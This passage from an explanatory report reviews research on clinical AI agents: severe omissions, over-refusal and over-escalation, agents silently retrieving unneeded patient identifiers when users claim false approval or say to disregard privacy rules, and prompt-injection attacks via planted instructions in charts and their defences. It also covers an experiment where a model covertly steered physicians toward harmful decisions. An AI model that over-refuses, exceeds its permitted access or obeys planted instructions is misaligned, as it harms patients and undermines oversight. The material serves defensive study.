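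The current version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

An adviser that recommended nothing would have made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, which is worse than any of the systems. That figure also shows how serious the omissions were. If the panel saw a severe danger in doing nothing in only 37% of cases, a severe omission was possible only in those cases. Suppose that 80% of the weakest system's severe errors were omissions, each in a different case:

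0.80 × 24.6% ÷ 37% ≈ 53%

On that assumption, the system left out something vital in about half of the cases where there was something vital to leave out.

These percentages do not predict how many patients would be injured. An AI marker compared the answers with the physicians' ratings and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, but it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Many omissions, though not necessarily the severe ones, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. Most of the cases were puzzling outpatient problems, so they provide little evidence about emergencies.

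The evidence of incomplete advice supports ranking missed escalation first, because the two failures can have the same cause. If an agent's model fails to identify the need for an urgent test, the agent will not call a clinician about it. Incomplete advice is not always a boundary violation itself, because the researchers had asked the models for advice.

Clinicians do not reliably fill the gaps. In a randomised trial within the study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations and scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either GPT-5.4's or the physicians' own.

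### Refusing or escalating too often

An agent can't avoid these omissions by saying less. A refusal leaves out everything the patient needed to know, and some patients who are refused will not ask anyone else. *IatroBench* (2026) scores language models from 0 to 4 on the harm their omissions cause. In one scenario about harm reduction (lowering the risks of something a person is likely to do anyway, such as taking drugs), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. Those four models' scores show that a model could respond without omitting much of importance.

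Handing a case to a clinician is safer than refusing to help, but it takes clinician time that other patients need. Cortico, a Canadian company that sells automation for medical records software, tested 20 models on when to escalate. The safest model missed 2% of the cases that needed escalation and escalated 28% of the benign ones.

The effect on a clinic depends on how many patients really need urgent attention. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 do:

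| | Need escalation | Do not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 49 | 266 | 315 |
| Agent does not escalate | 1 | 684 | 685 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 49 of the 315 escalated cases, or about 16%, would be urgent. Those 49 patients would wait among 266 others unless someone sorted the queue again. Staff who find that five out of six alerts are unnecessary may also check them less carefully, so an agent that escalates more could leave urgent patients less safe.

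Unnecessary escalation also delays care for the patients it is meant to protect, as when Doctronic's AI in Utah was too cautious about prescription renewals. A clinic where a nurse answers within minutes can use a more cautious agent than one where messages wait for days.

If the model and its information stay the same, making the agent more cautious usually means that it misses fewer cases it should hand over but hands over more cases unnecessarily. Better information can reduce both kinds of error. In the refill example, a cautious assistant that can't read outside letters might hand over every patient who takes lisinopril. If it could read the heart clinic's letter, it could hand over the patient who had just started spironolactone and prepare ordinary renewals for patients whose medicines had not changed.

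## Can an agent read records it does not need without anyone noticing?

If people check only an agent's answers, it can read records it does not need without anyone noticing. In tests on artificial patient records, three of five language models sometimes retrieved names, addresses and social security numbers for tasks that did not need them. In about half of those cases, none of the retrieved details appeared in the answer. The other two models rarely or never retrieved unneeded details under ordinary policies.

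Silent access occurs when an agent retrieves patient identifiers but its final answer shows no trace of the retrieval. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) designed the tests in *Accessed, never disclosed* to measure it. They are a separate group from the two Lee teams that tested prompt injection.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers generated records for 100 fictional patients and replaced the identifiers with unique invented values. Software could then search every answer for details that could have come only from those values.

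The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third returned ten kinds of identifier at once, and under its description the agent was to use it only when the task explicitly required identifiers. In each trial, the agent chose which tools to call, then wrote its answer from the results and could not make further calls.

Five of the nine tasks needed only clinical data: judging blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medicines, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking drug interactions. The other four needed an identifier, for example to confirm the patient's date of birth or insurance membership.

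The agent's standing instructions came in four versions. Three were ordinary: one contained no privacy instruction, one told the agent to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, and one set out an institutional policy that named the identifier tool as restricted. The fourth was an extreme case that urged the agent to gather everything with every tool.

The researchers also framed the requests in seven ways. One was a plain request. In the others, the user claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed an emergency, told the agent to disregard privacy rules, told it to fetch the full record first, or claimed without evidence to have approval for every tool call. Tasks that did not need identifiers used all seven framings, and the others used five:

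5 tasks × 7 framings × 4 policies × 100 patients = 14,000 trials

4 tasks × 5 framings × 4 policies × 100 patients = 8,000 trials

Three models completed all 22,000 trials in each of five wordings. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed them only once because of the cost. This made 17 rounds, or 374,000 trials in total.

### What the two rates measure

Both of the study's main measures apply to the tasks that did not need identifiers:

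tool invocation rate = trials in which the agent called the identifier tool ÷ all trials

silent access rate = trials in which it called the tool and no marker appeared in the answer ÷ all trials

Suppose an agent stages kidney disease for 100 patients. It calls the identifier tool for 20 of them, so the tool invocation rate is 20%. A marker appears in 8 of those 20 answers. The other 12 contain no marker, so the silent access rate is 12% of all patients.

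A reviewer who reads all 100 answers will find 8 of the 20 unneeded look-ups. The other 12 answers look the same as if the agent had never opened the identifiers, because a patient's kidney stage does not depend on her name. To find those 12 look-ups, the reviewer needs a record of the tool calls.

The silent access rate can be misleading when considered alone. If a developer trained this agent to keep identifiers out of its answers but not to stop retrieving them, the rate would rise from 12% to 20%, even though the agent would disclose less. The published rates are also upper limits, because the software may have missed identifiers that the agent reworded in its answers.

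### Which models looked

The first two columns of results combine the three ordinary policy levels.

| Model | Tool invocation rate | Silent access rate | Silent access rate, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

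At the ordinary levels, GPT-5.5 made unneeded calls only when it had no privacy instruction. At the extreme level, it called the tool in 20.9% of trials, and in 19.9% of trials it did so silently, with no sign of the call in its answer. Checking its answers would have caught about one in twenty of those calls.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded calls in 14,000 trials, even at the extreme level. This is solid evidence for these five tasks, but only in the one wording tested. The models ran with different reasoning settings, so the table compares them only loosely.

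#### The effect of pressure

The averages weight all seven framings equally, though real users would not use them equally often. With a plain request, the three models with higher rates called the tool in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials at the ordinary levels. Plain requests led to no silent access when either of the two privacy policies was in place. When the user claimed to have approval for every tool call, the same three models called the tool in 43% to 76% of trials.

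Suppose that 99% of requests are plain and 1% make such a claim. Using the highest of these rates, the overall rate of unneeded calls would be:

0.99 × 1.3% + 0.01 × 76% ≈ 2%

A hospital whose staff write ordinary requests should therefore expect a rate much closer to 2% than to 24% for tasks like these. But if a software template added a blanket approval to every request, the higher rates could apply to all of them.

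Under the strictest policy, almost all the remaining silent access came from trials that falsely claimed approval or told the model to disregard privacy rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus were most vulnerable to the false claim of approval, which led to silent access in 38% of Qwen's trials that used it. GPT-OSS-120b showed no silent access under that claim, but did in 7.6% of the trials that told it to disregard privacy rules. A test that used only one kind of pressure could therefore make a vulnerable model look safe.

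Lee and colleagues tested only pressure from the user, not text planted in a letter or note, so it remains unclear whether a false approval in a patient's chart would work as well.

#### Missed look-ups and the quality of answers

When its instructions limited access to what was strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 also failed to call the identifier tool in 15.4% of the trials that required it (about 300 of 2,000). An agent that skips a date-of-birth check could act on the wrong patient's record, which would usually be worse than reading an address unnecessarily. A clinic that tightens a privacy policy needs to test for both unnecessary and missed look-ups.

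The unneeded look-ups did not clearly improve the answers. GPT-5.4 graded completeness on a four-point scale, and none of the three models scored higher overall when it had called the tool. DeepSeek V4 Pro did score higher with the look-up under the false claim of approval, partly because a quarter of its answers without the look-up had no clinical content.

A second AI grader agreed only moderately well with GPT-5.4, so a small benefit from the extra reading remains possible. The lack of a clear benefit is unsurprising, because a social security number doesn't help with staging kidney disease. In a real chart, though, an old note that seems irrelevant may contain a useful clue, so extra reading could sometimes improve an answer.

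### A check before each call

Lee and colleagues also tested pre-execution gates, which are separate checks that allow or block a tool call before it runs. Under the strictest policy, DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed 1,356 unneeded calls and 3,832 needed ones. Three gates then evaluated the same calls without access to the identifiers.

| Gate | Silent access rate | Unneeded calls wrongly allowed | Needed calls wrongly blocked |
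|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72% | 1,356 (100%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro judges its own calls | 0.02% | 12 (0.9%) | 48 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judges them | 0% | 0 | 22 (0.6%) |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The starting rate is higher than DeepSeek's 2.2% in the earlier table because this experiment left out two of the milder framings and used all five wordings.

All 12 calls that DeepSeek wrongly allowed came from requests to disregard privacy rules. The gate could read the user's request as well as the agent's reasoning, so words that misled the agent could also mislead the gate. Claude made no such mistake, which may be a reason to use a different model as the gate. But Claude had also made no unneeded calls of its own, so the improvement may come from Claude being more careful, not from its being a different model.

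These results are an upper bound on how well such gates would work in a clinic. The researchers used a rule to decide which tasks needed identifiers and gave the gates the same rule. The fixed-rule gate looked up the researchers' label for each task, so it could not make an error.

A clinic would seldom have such a clear rule for every request. If a doctor asks an agent to adjust a patient's diabetes medicine and tell the patient, the agent needs the patient's phone number to send the message but not to choose the dose. A gate would have to infer this from the doctor's words, and reasonable people might disagree about some requests. The researchers also measured wrongly blocked calls only for plain and urgent requests, so the gates might wrongly block more calls when requests are framed in other ways.

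When a clinic knows the type of task in advance, it can withhold the identifier tool from the agent if the task does not require it. The clinic may then not need a model to judge each call.

### What counts as needed

The study classes each tool call as entirely needed or unneeded, which is crude. A call to confirm a date of birth counts as needed, even though it also returns the patient's passport number and eight other kinds of identifier. The agent could not request the date of birth alone.

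Poorly designed tools cause similar problems elsewhere. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and files, and found that the tools often returned sensitive material the task did not require. Training the agent to make fewer calls would not fix a tool that returns too much each time.

Whether a task needs identifiers is also less clear in practice than in the experiment. The researchers labelled the tasks themselves, using clinical guidelines, and no clinician reviewed the labels. Their invented records kept identifiers and clinical data apart, but a real letter often has the patient's name and address at the top. An agent that opens the letter to find a potassium result will also read the name and address.

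An unneeded call in the study would not necessarily break the law. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally requires hospitals to limit the use and disclosure of health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. But this requirement does not apply to disclosures to or requests by healthcare providers for treatment, according to the US health department's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*.

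HIPAA's minimum necessary restrictions apply when a hospital uses records internally for treatment, according to HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery*. But the hospital does not have to review each use. It can set access by role, and may let doctors and nurses see entire records when they need them for treatment.

Lee and colleagues present their test as a stricter rule that an institution could choose to impose on agents. There is a good case for imposing it, because an agent could read thousands of charts in a day, far more than a nurse with the same broad access would have time to open.

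### Over-reading without pressure

Agents can read too much even when nobody pressures them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,182 ordinary tasks in healthcare and 15 other fields. In each task, the agent could get the data it needed without exposing anything else. In one hospital case, the agent had to report two blood sugar measurements. It could request either those two values or the whole record, which also contained the patient's national identity number and home address.

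The agents retrieved data the task did not require in 6.8% to 52% of cases. GPT-5.1 did so in 21%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate. Lee and colleagues found far lower rates, 0.3% to 1.3%, for plain requests.

The older models may explain part of the difference, but so may the design. Lee and colleagues put the identifiers behind a separate tool with a warning in its description. In PrivacyPeek, the extra data was often in the same record or folder as the data the agent needed, which is closer to how many real charts work.

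In most cases of this over-reading, too, the final answer disclosed none of the protected information. The published breakdown of outcomes implies that this was true of 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the agent.

An agent that reads protected information but keeps it out of its answer can still disclose it later, because the information may remain in its context. After each task, the researchers asked a question about the protected information. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed it in 87% of the cases where it had read too much but kept the information out of its first answer. The agents also sometimes disclosed protected information when the researchers had detected no over-reading, so over-reading may not explain every disclosure.

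Zhang and colleagues tested five agents with a standing instruction to protect privacy. The instruction reduced over-reading from 21% to 12% of cases for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than half of the over-reading remained in all five agents.

Like a human reviewer, software that filters final answers misses sensitive data that agents share only internally. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested pairs of cooperating agents built on older models such as GPT-4o, both with and without attacks. In 62% of the healthcare runs, the final answer contained no leak, but the agents had used messages or a common memory to share sensitive data that the task did not require. In a separate test without attacks, a filter cut the leak rate in final answers from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%.

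Agents built on newer models still leak private information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on office tasks, with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In a single run, the agents sent protected information to someone who should not have received it in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. The rates also count only disclosures, so they do not show how often the agents read private information without passing it on.

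On average, the agents leaked 29% of the protected social security numbers but 85% of the protected personal preferences. Agents may also be more careful about retrieving formal identifiers than other private details. A test like Lee and colleagues', which used only identifiers as markers, could therefore miss an agent that reads a patient's old counselling notes when renewing her blood pressure tablets.

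## Which technical safeguards limit the damage?

The most dependable safeguards work outside the model. They restrict which tools an agent can call, which records its account can open and which orders the clinic's software will accept, so they still apply after a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake has misled the agent. They do much less to prevent false content in the agent's assigned work, such as a wrong diagnosis in a report it has to write. Written instructions, filters and better models make such errors less likely but can't rule them out.

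| Safeguard | What it receives | What it decides | Where it fails | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing separate; they sit in the model's context | How the model should treat what it reads | The model may not follow them | Fewer bad decisions |
| Input filter | Messages, letters and tool results | Whether the model may read them | False text that looks like an ordinary note | Fewer bad decisions |
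| Output filter | The agent's answer | Whether to release it | Errors that software can't recognise, and actions already taken | Less damage |
| Tools limited to the task | The type of task | Which tools the agent can call | Harm done with a permitted tool | Less damage |
| Separate identity, short-lived credentials | A request for access | What the agent can reach, and for how long | Misuse of permitted access | Less damage |
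| Isolation of untrusted text | Letters, web pages, tool results | Which actions the text can influence | Text that the task has to use | Less damage |
| Pre-execution gate | One proposed tool call | Whether it runs | Cases that need judgement | Less damage |
| Fixed clinical rules | Drug, dose, allergies, test results | Whether an order is within limits | Missing or false data in the record | Less damage |

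### Making a bad decision less likely

Written instructions, such as a warning to ignore commands in letters, are easy to add but often fail. Sakib and colleagues added such a warning to systems that answer medical exam questions. The attack success rate fell from 29% to 20% with the model Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 52% to 51% with Llama 3.3.

An input filter screens text before the model reads it. Most filters look for commands, so they may miss a false sentence in a chart if it contains none. With PromptArmor, the best existing filter that Sakib and colleagues tried, 10% to 24% of attacks still succeeded on the exam questions. On two other sets of medical cases, it flagged none of the planted text. Two other filters withheld the answer whenever they flagged a record, so a doctor in a clinic would get no help from the model.

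Sakib and colleagues then built a tool that checks whether the patient's findings support the clinical judgements in the record. A small model separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgement supports the system's answer, a larger model compares every judgement with the findings and with its built-in medical knowledge. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

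This check cut attack success on the exam questions to between 4% and 7%. An attacker who could rewrite the planted text up to five times after seeing the system's answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the check. The check also doesn't verify the findings themselves, so it can't catch a false laboratory result.

The check sometimes removes true information too. One system answered 89% of questions correctly from the original record and 98% when researchers added a true expert note, but only 93% when the check screened that note. The larger model keeps only the judgements it can confirm, so it is most likely to discard a specialist's advice on hard cases, where that advice is most useful.

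### Limiting what a bad decision can do

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. When an agent handles a prescription refill, the clinic's software can give it tools to read the chart and draft a renewal, but not to send email or order tests.

The agent also needs its own account, so that the clinic can restrict it, trace its actions and switch it off without affecting a doctor's account. If the agent's credentials (the passwords or digital keys that open its account) expire when the task ends, a thief has little time to use them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a further step, in which a separate program holds the credentials and attaches them to approved requests. An attacker who controlled the agent could still make those requests but couldn't copy the credentials and use them elsewhere.

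#### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Isolation divides the work so that the part of the system that acts never reads outside text directly. One design, CaMeL, uses the user's request to set the sequence of steps before it opens any documents. It then tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that the policy forbids. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on a general test of agents, but completed somewhat fewer tasks.

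In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) replayed 649 attacks that had worked against a single agent. When one agent read the text and another acted, two of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded when the reading agent also had to pass on its results in a fixed format. The researchers, who work for the security company Trend Micro, did not adapt the attacks to the new design, so zero successes is a best-case result.

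Isolating an agent from untrusted text is harder in medicine because the agent has to use what it reads. For example, a letter from a heart clinic should affect a decision about a refill. Even if a system prevents the letter from influencing which tools the agent uses, it must still let the agent use the letter to judge whether the drug is safe, so a false letter can distort that judgment.

#### Gates and clinical rules

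A gate that checks each step before it runs can use a fixed rule or another model's judgement. *ToolFence* (2026) notes that a model can assess steps nobody anticipated, but that decisions vary depending on the model used and repeated reviews add delay. Under favourable conditions, both kinds of gate stopped nearly all unneeded look-ups in Lee and colleagues' identifier tests.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule-based gate on agents that researched drug safety and needed approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without the gate, the agents queried the database without approval. The gate blocked all 40 unauthorised calls, and each time the agent then obtained approval and finished the task. The gate increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, with no loss of accuracy.

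Fixed clinical rules apply the same idea to the content of an order. Software checks the drug against a permitted list, the dose against a limit and the ingredients against the patient's allergies, and the model cannot override the result. Doctronic's drug list in Utah is one such rule.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, had AI models draft a safety policy for an agent that works in medical records. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 34 of the 57 relevant rules. The share was higher for customer service (42 of 51) and for a car's voice assistant (17 of 18). Software could not enforce rules such as staying neutral and not inventing information.

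Across the three settings, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules appeared only in their instructions. Enforcing the rules in software removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from a blocked call what went wrong and try a permitted alternative.

AI can help write the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) used AI to turn the same medical policy into enforceable code, which covered more of the policy than Hong and colleagues had covered by hand. A hospital would still need to check that the code does what the policy intends.

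A gate can also require evidence that the agent can't produce on its own. In a design from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent can prescribe a controlled drug only with separate digitally signed confirmations from the record system, the drug-interaction service and the register of prescribers' licences. Each confirmation expires and applies to one request, so the agent can't reuse an old one. *ClinGuard* (2026) also applies fixed rules to clinical agents' actions before they are carried out, but its creators have tried it only on stored hospital data and don't yet claim that it benefits patients.

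#### Filters on the answer

Output filters can be very reliable when the text they must block is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an AI attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary software that checked each reply before delivery let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The testers had planted those secrets, which makes them easier to recognise than a wrong dose or a missing warning.

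### The refill request behind these safeguards

In the refill example, suppose the heart clinic's letter contains a planted instruction to double the patient's lisinopril. A filter might remove the instruction, or the model might ignore it. If both fail and the model drafts a renewal at the higher dose, the software that creates renewals still rejects it, because it rejects any dose other than the existing one.

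The assistant might also try to order a potassium test without authority. Better instructions would make this less likely, but removing the ordering tool from refill tasks would prevent it, even though the clinic's general account permits such orders.

The missed interaction is harder to catch. If the assistant reads only the medicines list, which does not yet include spironolactone, the renewal passes every check on drug, dose and allergies. A signed confirmation from the interaction service would not help, because the service would check the same incomplete list.

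A rule that required a recent potassium result, taken directly from the laboratory system, would stop this renewal. It would also keep a false message that the heart clinic had checked her potassium from getting the renewal approved, because a message can't create a laboratory result. But the rule would delay renewals for many patients whose medicines have not changed and whose last test was months ago. The clinic has to decide how recent the result must be, and doctors can judge that better than security staff.

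### A medical report system, before and after

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested a set of safeguards on an application that writes hospital reports, including Covid-19 reports based on chest X-rays. The original design gave one agent every tool and built its instructions from data that users could alter on their own devices.

The redesign followed AI trust, risk and security management (TRiSM), a framework from the research firm Gartner. The new design split the work among four agents, each with only the data and tools for its part. The server assembled the instructions, a filter screened each request, and the system blocked any tool call not on a fixed list.

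Kearns ran 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes on five small commercial models, then repeated two of the routes on a redesigned system, for 500 trials in all. The third route, altering the request on its way from the user's device, worked 59% of the time against the original system. Kearns did not retest it because the redesign no longer took instructions from that data. Results for the other two routes depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

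| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 30 | 77% | 73% |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved X-ray records | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 13% | 4% |
| Misuse tools | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40% | 0% |

No attack disclosed a patient's record under the redesign. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign newly stopped, the model still attempted the harmful call, but the fixed list blocked it. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result, which required no forbidden tool or data. A report with a changed result looks normal, so it may be the most dangerous outcome for a patient.

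The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports in ordinary use from 72.5% to 86.5%. Of the 43 attacks that worked only against the original design, the filter stopped at most 6 and the tool list stopped another 6. The study doesn't show which parts of the redesign stopped the other 31.

Kearns wrote the attacks, built the filter and scored the results alone, knowing which design had produced each result. Kearns did not adapt the attacks to the finished redesign, and each ran once per model. The original design was also unusually insecure, so part of the improvement came from fixing an ordinary software flaw. Kearns works for a partner of the company that makes the development platform, but neither company funded the study.

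Kearns proposes having software copy the X-ray classifier's result into the report after the language model has finished, so that planted text can't change it. This seems promising for any value that comes from another trusted system, but the study did not test it.

### Nine agents at a health technology company

*Caging the Agents* covers more kinds of safeguard but provides weaker evidence, because Maiti ran no attack trials. It describes a zero-trust architecture, which trusts no component merely because it is inside the organisation's network. Its nine agents ran at a health technology company, and their listed roles were research and development, operations, and security auditing, not patient care.

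The design has four layers. A sandbox isolates each agent from the machine it runs on, a separate program holds the credentials, a network rule limits which internet addresses each agent can contact, and labels mark outside text as untrusted. Maiti calls the labels the most brittle layer because they work only if the model follows instructions about them.

The most useful findings concern everyday mistakes. On 11 March 2026, an auditing agent found four serious problems, which the team fixed that day. They included 12 access keys stored in one agent's start-up file, and credential files that other programs on the same machine could read. The auditing agent could reach all nine machines, so it was the fleet's most valuable target for attackers.

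The audit does not show that the full design works. The sandbox, the credential program and the limits on internet addresses were part of a version that the paper calls its "current migration target". Maiti describes 90 days of hardening, but the paper appeared in March, at most eight weeks after the first dated version of 3 February. Maiti also used reasoning rather than experiments to match nine of eleven failures from another team's tests to at least one layer. As an executive at the health technology company Commure and the founder of another firm, Maiti is not an independent evaluator.

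Neither paper reports an independent replication. Maiti has released the configurations and an artificial test fleet, so other researchers could attack the design. Kearns has kept the attack set private for security reasons but may share it with verified researchers.

### What the safeguards cost

The extra computing is usually cheap. The findings check by Sakib and colleagues costs about $2 per 1,000 records. In the TRiSM study, the redesign raised the cost of a report by at most 20% for four of the five models, and by up to 51% for the smallest. The typical report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. A delay of that length could matter in an emergency department, though hardly for a refill due next week.

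Safeguards can also block legitimate care, which is a more serious problem. A doctor may know that a recorded allergy is wrong, so a fixed allergy rule needs an override available to the doctor but not the agent. Filters can remove the benefit they are meant to protect, as when a memory defence described earlier rejected every entry.

Some safeguards send patient data to another company. Kearns used an OpenAI model in the filter, so the text of each request went to OpenAI even when the agent ran on Claude or Gemini. The study used artificial records. A hospital could run such a filter on its own computers but would need staff to maintain it.

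Technical safeguards would be hardest for small and rural hospitals to carry out. The security checklist by Goh and colleagues has 16 items, and the hospital's IT security team is responsible for seven of them, alone or with others. Those seven include testing a model for hidden behaviour, keeping audit logs and repeating attack tests. Goh and colleagues say their framework still needs validation in real health systems. No published study appears to measure the burden on small hospitals.

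A hospital with only a few IT staff will probably depend on its vendor for most of this work. Simple rules should be the easiest part to share, because a vendor can build a tool list or dose limit once for many customers. Hong and colleagues found that 95% of the enforceable rules in their three settings needed only simple checks.

### Contain the model or improve it?

Security specialists disagree about how far better models can solve prompt injection. Those who favour containment, including Maiti and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argue that the problem comes from the way language models work. Hong and colleagues add that a hospital needs to know whether an agent can ever leak a patient database, which a low average failure rate does not establish.

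AI developers have some evidence for optimism. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker used to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the training made the model highly robust. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also noted OpenAI's statement the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains evidence for both sides. On a fixed set of attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded only 1.0% of the time. The table gives the results of its other tests, none of them medical. The added safeguards inspect what the model reads and, in the browser test, block dangerous tool calls.

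| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, without added safeguards | Successful attempts, with them | Scenarios with any success, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.6% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding attackers' success rates were far above the 1.0% on the fixed set, though they had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which few real attackers would get.

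Fable 5.1 itself did better than the 56.9% suggests. Another of Anthropic's filters had sent many of the requests in that test to an older model, and all the successful attacks were among those requests, not the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This is good evidence that models can improve, although the requests that reached Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist. The test also shows that one safeguard can weaken another, so a hospital needs to test the complete product.

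Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), advising against relying on the model alone. With its outer defences switched off, the most robust model they tested resisted a persistent AI attacker in 66% of scenarios.

Scale also favours containment. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. If a planted passage that works 1% of the time reached 1,000 charts, an agent that read each chart once would follow it in about ten:

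1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Strict permissions are available now and would limit the damage in those ten cases, so a hospital has good reason to restrict tools, accounts and orders however robust its model becomes. Better models matter most against attacks that permissions contain poorly. In the TRiSM study, tight permissions stopped every attempt to misuse a tool but almost none of the false diagnoses that came through the clinical notes.

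## Who watches an agent in use, and what do they catch?

The most common safeguard on a clinical AI agent is a clinician who reviews its output. In recent experiments, however, junior clinicians overlooked most of a model's fabricated statements, and physicians made harmful decisions about half the time when a model was secretly steering them. A hospital can also check samples of finished cases, log what the agent does, test it after updates and use a second AI to supervise it.

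### What clinicians notice

Official guidance often relies on clinician review. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes the US Medicare agency's guidance on annual wellness visits, updated in November 2026. Under this guidance, AI may gather histories from the record, reconcile medication lists and draft a prevention plan, and the clinician reviews each one.

Automation bias, or too much trust in a computer's advice, makes such review less reliable. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article on AI and clinical reasoning. The article's clearest example is an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists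 rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training in AI does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions containing serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

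*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the group given error-free advice scored 90% and the group given advice with errors scored 76%. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors harmed only those participants' work, the 14-point gap between the groups means their scores fell by about 20 points.

Ashoo, a physician, also describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians were asked to find false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors might have found more.

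#### When the AI is trying to mislead

The most worrying result comes from Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician made decisions about anonymised cases with help from the same AI model under two conditions. The model had instructions to steer the physician towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. A panel of experts had agreed on both sets of options, and the physicians didn't know that the instructions differed.

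| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

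An attacker who changed a vendor's standing instructions could create the same situation in a hospital. The 49% is an estimate of what could happen after such an attack, not of how likely one is. The physicians also worked on written cases, without a patient, nurse or colleague who might have raised a doubt. But the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a doctor's judgement alone to detect a compromised agent, and a hospital that waits for staff complaints would probably not hear about one.

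### When errors stack

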